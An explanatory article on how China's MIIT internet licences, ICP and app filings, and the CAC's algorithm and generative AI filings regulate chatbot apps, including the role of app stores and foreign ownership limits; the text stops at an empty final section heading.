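# China's internet licensing and app filing rules as a control over AI apps

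## What China's internet licence and internet filing are

In mainland China, a company that offers a chatbot or another AI app to the public needs clearance from two authorities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecommunications and decides who may run an internet service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates what appears online. The MIIT's basic requirements date from 2000 and apply to news portals and shopping sites as well as AI products.

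A chatbot may therefore need permission from two regulators before the public can use it. The MIIT requires an ICP (internet content provider) filing or an ICP licence, and often both. If the chatbot is a mobile app, a ministry notice of July 2023 extends the filing to the app itself. The CAC may also require an algorithm filing and a filing or registration for generative AI. The Guangzhou industry and information technology bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* explains these CAC procedures to local companies.

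The MIIT writes the telecom rules and supervises them nationally, but each province's telecom regulator, called a communications administration, does the daily work. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005) requires each provider to file with the communications administration of its home province through the MIIT's online system. The MIIT inherited these filing rules from that ministry, its predecessor, and revised them in January 2024. The CAC coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government and polices content. In a draft regulation of July 2026, the CAC (2026) assigns market entry, market order and network resources to the telecom authority, and enforcement of the content rules to itself.

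### Decree 292

The legal basis for both the licence and the filing is the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (Measures on Internet Information Services), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued as Decree 292 in 2000. It defines an internet information service broadly, as providing information to online users through the internet. Article 3 divides these services into commercial ones, which provide information, web page production or the like for payment, and non-commercial ones, which provide open, shareable information free of charge. To operate, a commercial service must have a licence and a non-commercial service must have a filing.

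The two procedures differ mainly in how much the regulator decides. For a licence, the company applies to the provincial telecom regulator or the ministry, which has 60 days to approve or refuse the application and must give written reasons for a refusal. The applicant must show a business plan, a technical scheme and safeguards for network and information security. For a filing, the operator submits details of the organisation and the person responsible for the site, along with the web address and a description of the service. Once the papers are complete, the provincial regulator must accept the filing and issue a number. The operator doesn't have to explain how the service produces its content, so this filing gives officials no opportunity to examine a language model.

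Article 5 requires services in some fields to get another agency's consent before applying for a licence or filing. It used to name news, publishing, education, health care, drugs and medical devices, but the State Council (2025) removed the last three in a package of amendments. The change took effect on 20 January 2025, the date that Xinhua's *China trims administrative rules to boost business environment, opening up* (2024) gave for the whole package. Article 5 no longer names a field that covers medical chatbots, though its list ends in "etc." and other laws can still require consent. The amendments did not change the split between licence and filing or the penalties.

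Those penalties are much heavier for a missing licence than for a missing filing. A company that runs a commercial service without a licence faces an order to correct the violation, confiscation of its illegal income and a fine of three to five times that income. If it has no illegal income, or less than 50,000 yuan, the fine is 100,000 to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the regulator can order the website to close. For a non-commercial service without a filing, Decree 292 provides only for an order to correct the violation, and for closure if the operator refuses. Oddly, an operator that has a number but doesn't show it on its home page faces a fine of 5,000 to 50,000 yuan.

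Decree 292 also lets the telecom regulator punish providers that spread prohibited material. The police or state security organs deal with the offence under their own laws, but the authority that issued the licence can suspend the business or revoke the licence, and the authority that took the filing can close the site. The regulator may therefore have no control over an AI system's answers when the service enters the market, but can still shut the service down later because of them.

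The CAC has drafted a much larger revision with the MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, and its second round of public comment closed on 2 August 2026. According to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), the revision expands the rules from 27 articles to 94 and extends them from a narrow focus on market access to the whole life of a service. Under Article 8 of the draft, every internet information service would need the telecom authority's approval (核准), whereas a non-commercial one now needs only a filing (备案). Article 9 would add a licence for services that amount to a telecom business. The draft also has a separate section on AI-based services, which according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) covers the labelling of generated content and forbids providers to force AI features on users. The old text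 still applies for now, and in November 2026 Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's ICP License (B25)* (2026) still gave Articles 3 and 4 of Decree 292 as the rule in force.

### What the licence requires

The ICP licence is one kind of value-added telecommunications licence, the permit for services that run on top of the basic network. The official catalogue of telecom services lists it as category B25, "information services". The category covers supplying information to users over the internet or another public network, by collecting, developing and processing information and by building platforms for it. Zhong Lun (2024), a Chinese law firm, lists its main sub-types:

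- platforms that publish and deliver information
- search and query services
- online communities
- instant interaction
- information protection and processing

Morrison Foerster's *China Pilots Relaxed Foreign Ownership Limits*, a law firm's briefing for foreign investors, calls B25 "essentially a catch-all category" for online services that fit nowhere else.

Only a company registered in China can apply for the licence. According to Sabio, it needs registered capital of at least 1 million yuan to operate in one province, or 10 million to operate nationwide. It also needs at least three employees with local social insurance records, servers in mainland China and a clean telecom record over the past year. The licence lasts five years and the application is free. Sabio estimates that the process takes two to three months for an existing company. Sabio writes for AppInChina, which publishes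 foreign clients' apps under its own licence and so benefits when applying alone looks hard.

A commercial chatbot needs both a filing and a licence. Sabio's list of steps shows that, in practice, a service has to file through the company that hosts its servers before it can get a licence. Decree 292 leaves this unclear, because Articles 3 and 4 read as though a free service needs only a filing and one that charges needs only a licence.

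### When a chatbot counts as commercial

An app that sells subscriptions clearly needs the licence. Its users pay for information over the internet, which is what Article 3 describes, and Article 11 bars an operator with only a filing from offering any paid service. In June 2026, Yicai carried an announcement from ByteDance's chatbot Doubao that the functions ordinary users rely on every day would stay free, but an operator that keeps such functions free and charges for others still needs the licence.

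Sources disagree on whether a free chatbot needs a licence. Read literally, the rules require only a filing. Sabio's test, which asks whether the platform earns revenue, gives the same result unless the service sells advertising space, which on this view already calls for a licence. Zhong Lun's lawyers warn against treating the fee as the test, because a product like ChatGPT is a business whether or not it charges, unlike a research or charitable project. They write that regulators often look instead at whether the service matches a category in the telecom catalogue. Because B25 is so wide, nearly any chatbot that a company runs would need a licence under that approach.

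The wording of Article 3 partly supports Zhong Lun's view. A non-commercial service must be free and must also offer information that is open and shareable, as a public web page does. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, and nobody else sees it, so a free chatbot may not fit neatly into either the commercial or the non-commercial definition. The penalties also give a cautious company a reason to get the licence, since the fine for operating a commercial service without one starts at 100,000 yuan even if the service has earned nothing. If the State Council adopts the 2026 draft as it stands, the argument about fees should become mostly irrelevant, because the test in Article 9 is whether the service is a telecom business, which is close to the test Zhong Lun says regulators already apply.

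Some companies sell access to their models to other developers, who build them into their own products. The buyer is then a business, and the "user" is often software on the buyer's server. Under Sabio's guide, the seller would need a B25 licence, because the guide counts subscriptions to software and cloud tools, including those sold to businesses, among the business models that need a licence. The service might instead fall under the catalogue's B21 category, which covers online data processing and transaction processing. Decree 292 does not settle which licence, if any, the seller needs, and a developer who builds a public chatbot on the model faces the same question about the chatbot.

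Han Kun (2025), another Chinese law firm, advises companies that supply generative AI to business customers to examine who the eventual audience is, how the service reaches it and how far the output may spread. These factors bear on whether the service is public under the AI rules. Han Kun treats the telecom licence as a further check, especially for companies with foreign shareholders. A supplier could therefore conclude that its model is not a public AI service and still need a telecom licence to sell it.

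### Reading a filing number

Decree 292 requires the number to appear prominently on the home page, so anyone can see whether a site has one. The format is the same for every kind of service, including news sites and chatbots. For example, the Inner Mongolia News website, which republished CCTV's *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026), shows 蒙ICP备2024021082号-2 in its footer.

The first character, 蒙, is the abbreviation for Inner Mongolia, whose communications administration accepted the filing. "ICP备" marks it as an ICP filing. The digits give the year, 2024, and a serial number, 021082. The final "-2" identifies the second site under the same operator's filing. The number links to the MIIT's public filing website. A licence has its own number, often with 证 ("permit") in place of 备, or with the prefix B2, the catalogue's code for this class of service.

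The same footer also has a police registration number and a permit for online audiovisual programmes, each from a different authority. An ICP number identifies who registered the site and where. It does not show that anyone has reviewed the content, let alone an AI model behind it.

### Why a foreign AI company cannot simply apply

The applicant has to be a Chinese company, so a foreign developer would need to set one up or find a partner, and would then face limits on foreign ownership. A State Council (2022) decision, in force since May 2022, keeps the foreign share of a company providing value-added telecom services to no more than 50 per cent, unless the state provides otherwise. The main exception Morrison Foerster found for B25 was for app stores, and it applied only to some investors and places. Under Article 17 of Decree 292, a commercial provider also needs the ministry's consent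 before it enters a joint venture with foreign investors or lists its shares, at home or abroad.

In April 2024 the MIIT announced a pilot that lifts the cap for some services in Beijing, Shenzhen, Hainan and parts of Shanghai. The pilot covers all types of data centre, content delivery network, internet access and online data processing services. It covers only two sub-types of B25: platforms that publish and deliver information (excluding news, publishing, audiovisual and cultural services), and information protection and processing. It does not cover search, online communities or instant interaction.

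Whether the pilot helps a chatbot's owner depends on where the chatbot falls on that list. A chatbot that answers questions looks much like a search and query service or an instant interaction service, and the 50 per cent cap still applies to both. A company could argue that its model only processes information that users supply, but the regulator would have to agree. Sabio describes the pilot more loosely, as allowing wholly foreign-owned companies in the four places to apply for B25. Morrison Foerster's account is safer to rely on because it follows the circular's list of services.

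A company that qualifies has to register in a pilot area and keep its servers there, but it may serve customers across the country. The circular also allows the authorities to suspend the pilot or end it early, for instance if they cannot ensure cybersecurity supervision or if violations become frequent. Morrison Foerster's lawyers had not seen such a clause in earlier market openings and took it as a possible sign that the ministry had reservations.

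Xinhua's *China approves pilot operations in value-added telecom services* (2025) reported the first 13 pilot approvals in February 2025. By June 2026 the total was 166, according to Xinhua's *166家外资企业获增值电信业务经营试点批复* (2026). China had more than 3,100 foreign-invested telecom companies, so the great majority had entered by other routes. The 166 also include data centre and internet access businesses, so the figure is a poor measure of how open the market is to foreign chatbots. Yicai's *三部门：稳妥有序推进增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the MIIT, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission promised to continue the pilot in a "steady and orderly" way and to push for a telecommunications law.

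Outside the pilot, a foreign company can take a Chinese partner that owns at least half the shares, or have a licensed Chinese company operate the product, a service AppInChina sells. Some investors use a variable interest entity, a structure that gives them control by contract over a Chinese licence holder whose shares they do not own. In every case, the licence holder is at least half Chinese-owned. The CAC still regulates the model itself, and Han Kun sees no mature route yet to meeting its requirements for foreign AI whose workings the Chinese operator cannot inspect.

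## How the 2023 app filing works and who enforces it

Decree 292 has always been broad enough to cover apps as well as websites. For years, though, the authorities enforced it only against websites, according to Mondaq's *China sets filing requirements for smart phone applications*. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), an international law firm, wrote that practice on apps had varied widely between localities. Even so, most Chinese app stores, including Tencent's and Huawei's, had asked for an ICP filing since at least 2017, according to Reuters' *Apple enforces new check on apps in China as Beijing tightens oversight* (2023). The MIIT's notice of July 2023 settled the matter, according to Global Law Office (2023), a Chinese law firm. An app that provides an internet information service in mainland China must have a filing before its operator may offer the service.

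### The legal basis and the ministry's reasons

The notice relies on Decree 292 and on the Law against Telecom and Online Fraud, which took effect on 1 December 2022. Article 23 of that law requires anyone who sets up a mobile app to get a licence from the telecom authority or file with it, as state rules provide. It also requires companies that package or distribute apps to record and verify the developer's real identity, and to verify the app's function and purpose. The law leaves the procedure to the regulators, and the MIIT set it out in its *Notice of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology on the Record-filing* (2023).

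The ministry gave its reasons in an official interpretation, which appeared in China Electronics News' *着力提升对APP监管效能 促进互联网行业高质量发展* (2023). It cited Article 23 and Xi Jinping's instructions on fighting fraud, and argued that apps should register as websites do because they had become a major carrier of internet information services. Fraud was the immediate reason, but the duty applies to every connected app. Neither the notice nor the interpretation mentions AI.

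The rule also covers mini-programs, which run inside a larger app such as Tencent's messaging app WeChat, and "quick apps", which open without installation. An app that works entirely offline is usually exempt, according to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's Mobile App Filing* (2026), but a chatbot that calls a model on a server would not be.

The MIIT's older regulation on non-commercial filings, the *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法*, was revised in January 2024 but still defines a non-commercial service as one that a person or organisation provides through a website. The detailed rules for apps therefore remain in the notice, which Sabio's guide, updated in July 2026, still treats as the basis of the procedure.

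### From the form to the number

A company filing a chatbot app first completes a registration form and a letter of commitment. According to China Briefing's *All Apps and Mini Programs to be Registered by End of March*, the form requires the company's name, address and business licence, and the identity card and contact details of its representative and of the person responsible for the service. The company then lists the app's name, domain names, operating platform, package name (the app's identifier in a phone's operating system) and software development kits (ready-made blocks of code). It also names its host and gives the location and IP addresses of its servers. None of these items concerns the language model, its training data or its answers.

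The company must apply to the regulator through either its network access provider, here the cloud host, or a distribution platform, meaning an app store or a host of mini-programs. The notice requires this intermediary to check the company's identity and network details, and forbids it to submit the application if it knows or should know that the information is inaccurate. The intermediary then submits the application online to the communications administration of the company's home province, here Zhejiang.

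The administration has 20 working days to decide on the filing. If the papers are complete and accurate, it issues a number and publishes the filing. If they are not, it refuses the filing and explains why. The company must show the number prominently in the app, with a link to the ministry's filing system, and the app store must also show the number. In the format Sabio gives, with Tencent's game Honor of Kings as the example, the number ends in the letter A. When the registered information changes, the company must update the filing with the same administration.

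The ministry presented the process as easy. In its interpretation of the rules, it stressed that companies don't have to apply in person, and that those with a website filing need only add the details of their app. That is a fair description of the form, but a new company must meet other requirements first. Sabio lists a Chinese legal entity, servers in mainland China and an ICP filing for every domain the app uses, plus an ICP licence if the app earns revenue. For a foreign company without a Chinese subsidiary, Sabio estimates that the whole process takes 7 to 14 months, including one or two for the app filing.

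A foreign company cannot file in its own name, although the notice does not explicitly exclude foreigners. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the obstacle is the supporting documents, which must include either the business licence of a company registered in China or a Chinese national's identity card. A Chinese individual can therefore file.

Mini-programs follow a similar route, with their host platform as the intermediary. On WeChat, according to China Briefing, the operator uploads a business licence and identity documents, and the person in charge passes a face check. WeChat reviews the application within one or two working days. The applicant then receives a text message from the number 12381 and has 24 hours to confirm it on the ministry's system. The provincial administration begins its review only after that confirmation, so Tencent can turn back an application before any official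 has seen it.

In some fields, the operator must first get another authority's approval and attach the approval document to its application. The notice names news, publishing, education, film and television, and religion, but its list is open-ended. In education, this has led the authorities to issue their own number, which looks much like the MIIT's but doesn't replace it. For example, the Beijing education authority's list of filed apps for May 2026 includes an app from the tutoring company New Oriental under the number 教APP备1100001号. As an education app, an AI tutor would presumably need both numbers.

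### Stores, hosts and phone makers as enforcers

The notice forbids network access providers from connecting an unfiled app, distribution platforms from distributing it and phone makers from pre-installing it, so officials do not have to find every unfiled app themselves. A developer who offers the app on its own website instead of through a store still needs a host, and a host in mainland China is not allowed to serve an unfiled app. Hosting abroad avoids that check, but stores in China still cannot distribute the app.

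The same companies, along with the app's operator, must also watch for prohibited information, even after the number has been issued. If they find any, they must stop its transmission, delete it, keep records and report it to the telecom authorities. The MIIT can use this duty to regulate a chatbot's output, which it cannot do through the registration form.

The penalties help explain why a store would cooperate. Under Article 41 of the anti-fraud law, an internet company that distributes an app without verifying the developer's identity or the app's functions faces a warning, public criticism or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine rises to between 500,000 and 5 million yuan, and the authorities can suspend the business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the responsible managers up to 200,000 yuan each. The store can have more to lose than the operator of a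 non-commercial app, because Decree 292 sets no fine for a missing filing. Article 41 punishes the failure to verify rather than the distribution of an unfiled app, but a store that demands a filing number has some evidence that it checked who the developer was.

The notice set out four stages:

- By the end of August 2023, hosts and distribution platforms had to connect their own filing systems to the ministry's.
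- From September 2023 to March 2024, operators of existing apps had to file. New apps had to file before launch.
- From April to June 2024, the MIIT and the provincial administrations were to inspect apps, hosts, stores and phone makers, and deal with apps that had not filed.
- From July 2024 onwards, the provincial administrations were to have hosts, stores and phone makers assess the accuracy of the filed information regularly.

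Companies treated the start of the inspections as a firm deadline. WeChat told operators that it would shut down unfiled mini-programs from 1 April 2024, according to Global Times' *China strengthens management of domestic apps, mini programs* (2023). In February 2024, the cloud host Unicloud sent its customers a similar warning, titled *Unregistered APPs To Be Removed From Platform Starting April 1*, and described the rule as "registration before service".

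It is unclear how many apps these companies removed. The MIIT publishes figures on app enforcement, but they mostly concern other breaches. *关于2023年第三季度电信服务质量的通告* (2023), the MIIT's report on telecom services for the third quarter of 2023, mentions the stores' duty to act as "gatekeepers" (守门员). It counts 54 apps and development kits that the ministry publicly named for infringing users' rights, and 63 problem apps that the Internet Society of China removed with stores and security firms. It gives no total for filings, but registration had only just begun that September.

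The MIIT also requests removals for reasons other than a missing filing number. In 2026, Apple warned a developer that the ministry would demand the removal of an app from the Chinese store unless the app complied with rules on personal information by 20 April. The ministry can demand removal for any breach within its remit, so a removal alone is poor evidence that the filing rule is working.

### Apple's partial enforcement

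Apple was the main exception among the large stores. Its Chinese store offered many foreign apps whose developers had no Chinese company and no filing. MacTech's *New apps must have a government license before being offered* (2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Apple executives met Chinese officials to discuss their concerns before the rule took effect. On 29 September 2023, Apple began asking developers for a filing number when they submitted new apps. Reuters noted that full compliance could affect hundreds of thousands of apps, including X and Telegram.

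Reuters also reported that Apple's store was absent from the first official list of app stores that had completed filings. That list probably belongs to the CAC's register of distribution platforms, which covers the stores themselves and is separate from the MIIT's filing for each app. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, recorded a second list of 23 companies on the CAC's register in April 2024.

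As of 2026, Apple still seems to enforce the filing number requirement unevenly. Sabio's *How Can I Publish on the Apple App Store China?* (2026) says that a Chinese company cannot publish there without a filing, while a foreign company is asked for the number but can publish without it. Sabio's employer sells filing services and would gain from describing Apple as strict, which makes the claim about foreign companies more credible. A developer's blog post, *Developing mobile apps for the China market in 2026*, likewise interprets Apple's documentation as requiring the number only for "some apps".

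Apple's *View China mainland compliance information* similarly distinguishes between mainland Chinese and foreign organisations for identity checks under the anti-fraud law. If a developer is an organisation based in mainland China, Apple displays its verified Chinese company name and official registration code on the app's page. The document sets no such requirement for foreign organisations, but its new declarations about AI features, due by 31 January 2027, apply to every app in the Chinese store.

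Foreign apps without a filing number are still on sale after the ministry's inspection period, but their developers can't count on this lasting. Sabio points to China's licensing rule for paid games, which dates from 2016 but which Apple did not strictly enforce until 2020. On 1 August of that year, Apple removed 26,575 games from its Chinese store before noon. Enforcement of the app filing could follow the same course.

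### A filing or an approval?

The ministry calls the procedure a filing (备案), which suggests notifying the government, but many outsiders saw it as more than that. You Yunting, a lawyer at DeBund Law Offices in Shanghai, said in August 2023 that the order effectively required the ministry's approval, according to a Reuters report that the Bangkok Post carried. The law firm Winston & Strawn called the procedure a "pseudo-approval process" in *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023). TechNode's *China's regulatory authority mandates approval for all mobile applications* (2023) used "approval" in its headline and "registered" in its text.

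Small developers cared more about the cost. Li An, who ran a five-person studio, told Jiang in *China's small independent developers see local innovation being stifled* that the filing would raise expenses for developers with existing apps and deter small firms that were still trying out ideas. Li also feared that a wait of up to 20 days would end the quick launches and rapid changes that Li considered an important advantage of China's software industry.

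The filing requirement can delay the launch of a new app, which has to wait for its number, but it is less of a concern for later changes. The notice requires an update when the registered information changes, and an ordinary new version may not change the app's name, domains or package name. Judging by the fields that China Briefing lists, a company could even replace the model behind its chatbot without updating the filing, as long as the change did not involve a new domain, server or development kit.

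Xie Yongjiang, a specialist in internet law at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Global Times that strict registration and review would help prevent gambling, fraud and pornography in apps, and would help with privacy leaks as AI developed. A verified name in the filing makes it easier to trace a fraudster, but the form seems unlikely to reveal pornography or a data leak because it includes nothing that would show either one.

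The lawyers and the ministry are mostly describing different parts of the process. For the company, the filing works like an approval, because without a filing number the app cannot lawfully launch and no store or host may serve it. But officials have much less discretion than they would in a normal approval. Under the notice, the provincial administration must process any application whose papers are complete and accurate, and it has no stated power to refuse an app because it seems harmful, badly designed or politically unwelcome. Officials have far more to judge when a company applies for an ICP licence.

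The telecom authorities still have some discretion. The notice allows them to adjust the registration form and the letter of commitment "in light of actual circumstances". They can refuse an application as incomplete if it lacks a required item, so they could add a field for, say, proof of an AI filing and then refuse every chatbot that lacked it, without assessing any chatbot. The provinces have some latitude too. According to China Briefing's summary, WeChat's guide tells applicants to supply any further materials that their provincial administration requires. The notice requires the administration to explain a refusal but sets out no appeal process.

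The ministry's wording also partly supports the lawyers' view. In its interpretation, the ministry describes the website filing, the model for the app filing, as 备案核准, which combines the words for "filing" and "verification and approval". The 2026 draft revision of Decree 292 would use 核准 alone for every internet information service. For apps, that change may partly put into law what hosts and app stores have enforced since 2023.

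## How the CAC's AI filings differ and where they meet the MIIT's

A company can complete the MIIT's app filing without describing the model behind its chatbot. The CAC collects that information through three procedures with similar names. In the algorithm filing, a provider explains how its algorithm works. In the generative AI filing, officials also test the model. The generative AI registration is a lighter procedure for apps that call a model already on file.

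All three apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The AI rules don't define that group, so lawyers borrow a definition from security assessment rules that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018. Those rules list forums, chat rooms, short video, livestreaming and mini-programs, and any other service that gives the public a channel to express opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. A chatbot app that talks privately with one user doesn't obviously belong on the list, but Han Kun's lawyers advised in August 2023 that a service could count if it was open to unspecified users or let them comment or post. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru warn in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* that any information service for the public could count. A company that uses a model only inside its own business falls outside the generative AI rules.

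### The algorithm filing

The CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms introduced the algorithm filing. They cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that personalise feeds, rank items, filter searches or dispatch work. In January 2023 the deep synthesis rules extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. When a chatbot runs on another company's model, both companies have to file.

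The provider applies through the CAC's online system. It first submits its own details, and once officials have checked them, it adds information about the algorithm and the product. The Guangzhou guide lists four documents: a letter of commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm security, a self-assessment report and a text for publication. The published text covers the algorithm's basic principle, how it runs, where the company uses it and why. According to the guide, any local company that uses recommendation algorithms must file, but Article 24 of the rules limits the duty to services that can influence opinion or mobilise people.

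Under these rules, a provider can launch its service first and file within ten working days. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a number or, if documents are missing, refuse and explain why. Han Kun found in 2023 that the process usually took two to three months in practice because officials often wanted corrections.

A provider that doesn't file faces a warning and an order to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the case is serious, regulators can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Running a commercial service without an ICP licence carries heavier fines.

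### The generative AI filing

The generative AI filing is based on Article 17 of the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing but doesn't mention a separate filing for generative AI services. The CAC has developed that separate filing in applying the measures.

The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office and assesses its own model before it applies. According to the Guangzhou guide, it must describe how the model works, what data it was trained on and how the company reviews content. It also submits:

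- a security assessment report
- the user agreement and privacy policy
- its rules for labelling training data
- its blocked keywords and test questions

Since February 2024, companies have also had a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, on basic security requirements for these services.

The company must supply two kinds of test account, one with its additional content filters and one without, so officials can compare what the model produces by itself with what a user would see. The provincial office checks the papers and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises its papers or adjusts the model and tries again. If it passes, the province forwards the application to the national CAC, which checks the papers again and does its own technical review. A company that fails at this stage has to start over.

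Neither the interim measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a time limit for these reviews. Han Kun's estimate of two to three months covers only the algorithm filing, so it is a poor guide to how long a procedure with two rounds of testing takes. The telecom regulator, by contrast, has a fixed deadline for each of the app filing and the licence.

### The generative AI registration

Many developers, instead of training a model, send their users' questions to another company's model through an API, a connection between two programs, and display the answers in their own app. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) has local CAC offices register apps and features that directly call a filed model. The interim measures don't mention this procedure either.

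The Guangzhou guide lists the same materials for registration as for the full filing, except the security assessment report. Article 17 still requires the assessment itself if the service can influence public opinion. The guide also describes a single route for both procedures, ending at the national CAC, but the CAC's own announcement is newer and more authoritative on who handles registrations. A registered app receives an "online number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number.

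The lighter route is only for developers that call the filed model "directly" (直接调用). A developer that trained the model further on its own data might no longer qualify, and would then need the full filing.

The CAC's latest totals, as of 31 October 2026, are 1,245 services filed and 955 apps or features registered. The earlier figures below come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *China Approves Massive Wave of AI Services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

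| Date | Services filed | Apps or features registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have started to outpace filings. In 2025 the CAC added 446 filings and its local offices added 330 registrations. In the first ten months of 2026 they added 497 filings and 520 registrations. The local offices registered 68 apps or features in May and June, and 224 in September and October. Developers seem to be building more of their new products on models already on file. The announcement gives no figure for failed applications, so we can't tell from the totals how strict the tests are.

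### The clearances side by side

| Clearance | What officials examine | Who decides | Grounds for refusal | Who must turn the app away without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICP filing and app filing (MIIT) | The operator's identity, domains, servers and app details | Communications administration | Incomplete or inaccurate papers | Hosts, stores and phone makers, for an unfiled app |
| ICP licence (MIIT) | The company, its business plan, technical scheme and security safeguards | MIIT or communications administration | Failure to meet the licence conditions | Decree 292 gives stores no duty to check |
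| Algorithm filing (CAC) | The provider's account of its algorithm and security management | National or provincial CAC | Incomplete papers | Stores |
| Generative AI filing (CAC) | The model, its training data, its safeguards and its answers | Provincial CAC, then national CAC | Unsatisfactory papers or test results | Stores |
| Generative AI registration (CAC) | The app or feature and its use of a filed model | Local CAC office | Unsatisfactory papers or test results | Stores, if "filings" in the deep synthesis rules includes registrations |

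On paper, the algorithm filing is more like the MIIT's app filing than the CAC's model tests, because officials must issue a number once the documents are in order. Chinese scholars still disagree about what kind of legal act the algorithm filing is. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that this dispute has held the system back, and would treat the filing as a factual act by the administration, not as a decision about the company's rights. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025) similarly calls for the law to confirm that the authority's job is to receive the documents and review the procedure. Under either proposal, officials would have little basis for refusing a filing because they disliked the algorithm, whereas they can refuse a generative AI filing because of the model's answers.

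The MIIT also has its own security assessment, which complicates the division between operator and model. According to Han Kun, the ministry issued a guide to assessing new internet technologies and services in 2016, then industry standards for instant messaging, content distribution, search and big data. In 2017 it drafted a rule requiring telecom businesses to assess a new internet service before opening it to the public, or whenever the telecom regulator told them to in writing. The draft had apparently not taken effect by August 2023, but Han Kun wrote that substantial assessments were already under way under the standards. The lawyers warned that an AI provider might face separate assessments from the CAC, the police and the telecom regulator, and couldn't tell whether the authorities would merge them.

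### Where the two systems meet

The MIIT jointly issued the main AI rules with the CAC and other agencies. The CAC drafted the algorithm rules alone, but the MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator joined it in issuing the final version, as Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) noted with their English translation. The CAC kept the coordinating role. It also published the draft generative AI measures by itself in April 2023, and six other bodies, including the MIIT, joined it in issuing the final text that July.

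The MIIT can act against a chatbot under the AI rules as well as under Decree 292, although co-signing those rules gives it no vote on AI filings. Article 16 of the interim measures leaves each department to supervise generative AI within its existing duties. Article 19 lets the "relevant" departments demand an explanation of a provider's training data, labelling rules and algorithm during an inspection, and the MIIT could use that power within its telecom remit. Under Article 21 of the deep synthesis rules, if the CAC or another competent department finds a serious information security risk, it can require a provider to suspend information updates, new user accounts or other services.

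Article 23 of the interim measures connects the AI rules to the ICP licence. Where a law or administrative regulation requires a permit for a generative AI service, the provider must obtain it. The article creates no new permit, but a provider that needs an ICP licence and doesn't have one also breaches the AI measures. The clause covers only permits (行政许可), so it applies less clearly to the ICP filing and the app filing. Article 23 also requires foreign investment in generative AI to comply with the foreign investment rules, including the cap on foreign ownership. It doesn't require the CAC to wait for the telecom regulator, or the telecom regulator to wait for the CAC.

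Under Article 33 of the algorithm rules, the CAC must cancel a provider's algorithm filing if the provider receives a penalty such as closure of its website or loss of its business permit for a serious violation. If the MIIT revokes a company's ICP licence on those grounds, the company therefore loses its algorithm filing too. The rules contain no clause that would cancel the ICP licence when the CAC withdraws an algorithm filing.

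The two systems meet most directly at the app store. The MIIT's 2023 notice bars app stores from distributing unfiled apps. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules also requires stores to check an AI app's "security assessments, filings, and other such situations", in the translation reproduced by AGORA, an archive of AI laws. If the app breaks state rules, the store must refuse it, issue a warning, suspend it or remove it.

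This check can mean a company has to file earlier. The algorithm rules allow ten working days after launch, but a cautious store may want the filing number before it lists the app. Stores face less legal risk under this rule than under the anti-fraud law, though, because the penalty clause in the deep synthesis rules covers service providers and their technical suppliers but doesn't mention stores.

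Since 1 September 2025, app stores have also had to check AI apps' labelling materials. The CAC, the MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator jointly issued the labelling measures, which require AI services to label what they generate. A chatbot must display a visible notice in its text or interface, and any file it generates must carry a hidden label in its metadata that includes the provider's name or code. Under Article 7, in AGORA's English text, a store reviewing an app must find out whether it offers generative AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. The app's provider must include the same kind of materials in its algorithm filing and security assessment.

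In November 2025, the CAC announced warnings, correction orders and app store removals over missing labels, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### A start-up's route to launch

Suppose that a start-up in Guangzhou builds a writing assistant on another company's filed model. It wants to sell subscriptions through a phone app in a Chinese app store and a mini-program in WeChat. It would need these clearances, roughly in this order:

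1. An ICP filing for its domain, through its cloud host. This can hold up both the licence and the app filing.
2. An ICP licence, because it charges users. This holds up the paid service and, on Sabio's list of requirements, the app filing too.
3. A generative AI registration with the provincial CAC office. This can hold up the store listing, but not the MIIT's clearances.
4. An algorithm filing with the CAC. By law this can follow the launch, so it holds up the listing only if the store wants the number first.
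5. An app filing for the phone app and another for the mini-program. WeChat submits the second one. Each holds up its own launch.
6. The store's review, in which the store checks the app filing, the AI clearances and the labels. WeChat hosts mini-programs and so has similar duties as a distribution platform.

The start-up can apply for the CAC's and the MIIT's clearances at the same time, since neither regulator has to wait for the other. But it makes sense to start with the ICP filing, because the CAC's reviewers need test accounts on a working product, and a mainland host can't properly serve the product's website until the domain has a filing.

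A free assistant might not need the licence, but it would need every other clearance. Once the service is running, the CAC's announcement requires it to display the model's name and filing or online number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, in addition to the MIIT's filing number.

The start-up also depends on the model's developer keeping its generative AI filing, because the lighter procedure requires the assistant to call a filed model. If the developer lost its filing, the start-up could switch to another filed model, but it would have to display the new model's details and would probably need to register again.

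## What the rules have done to AI apps in practice

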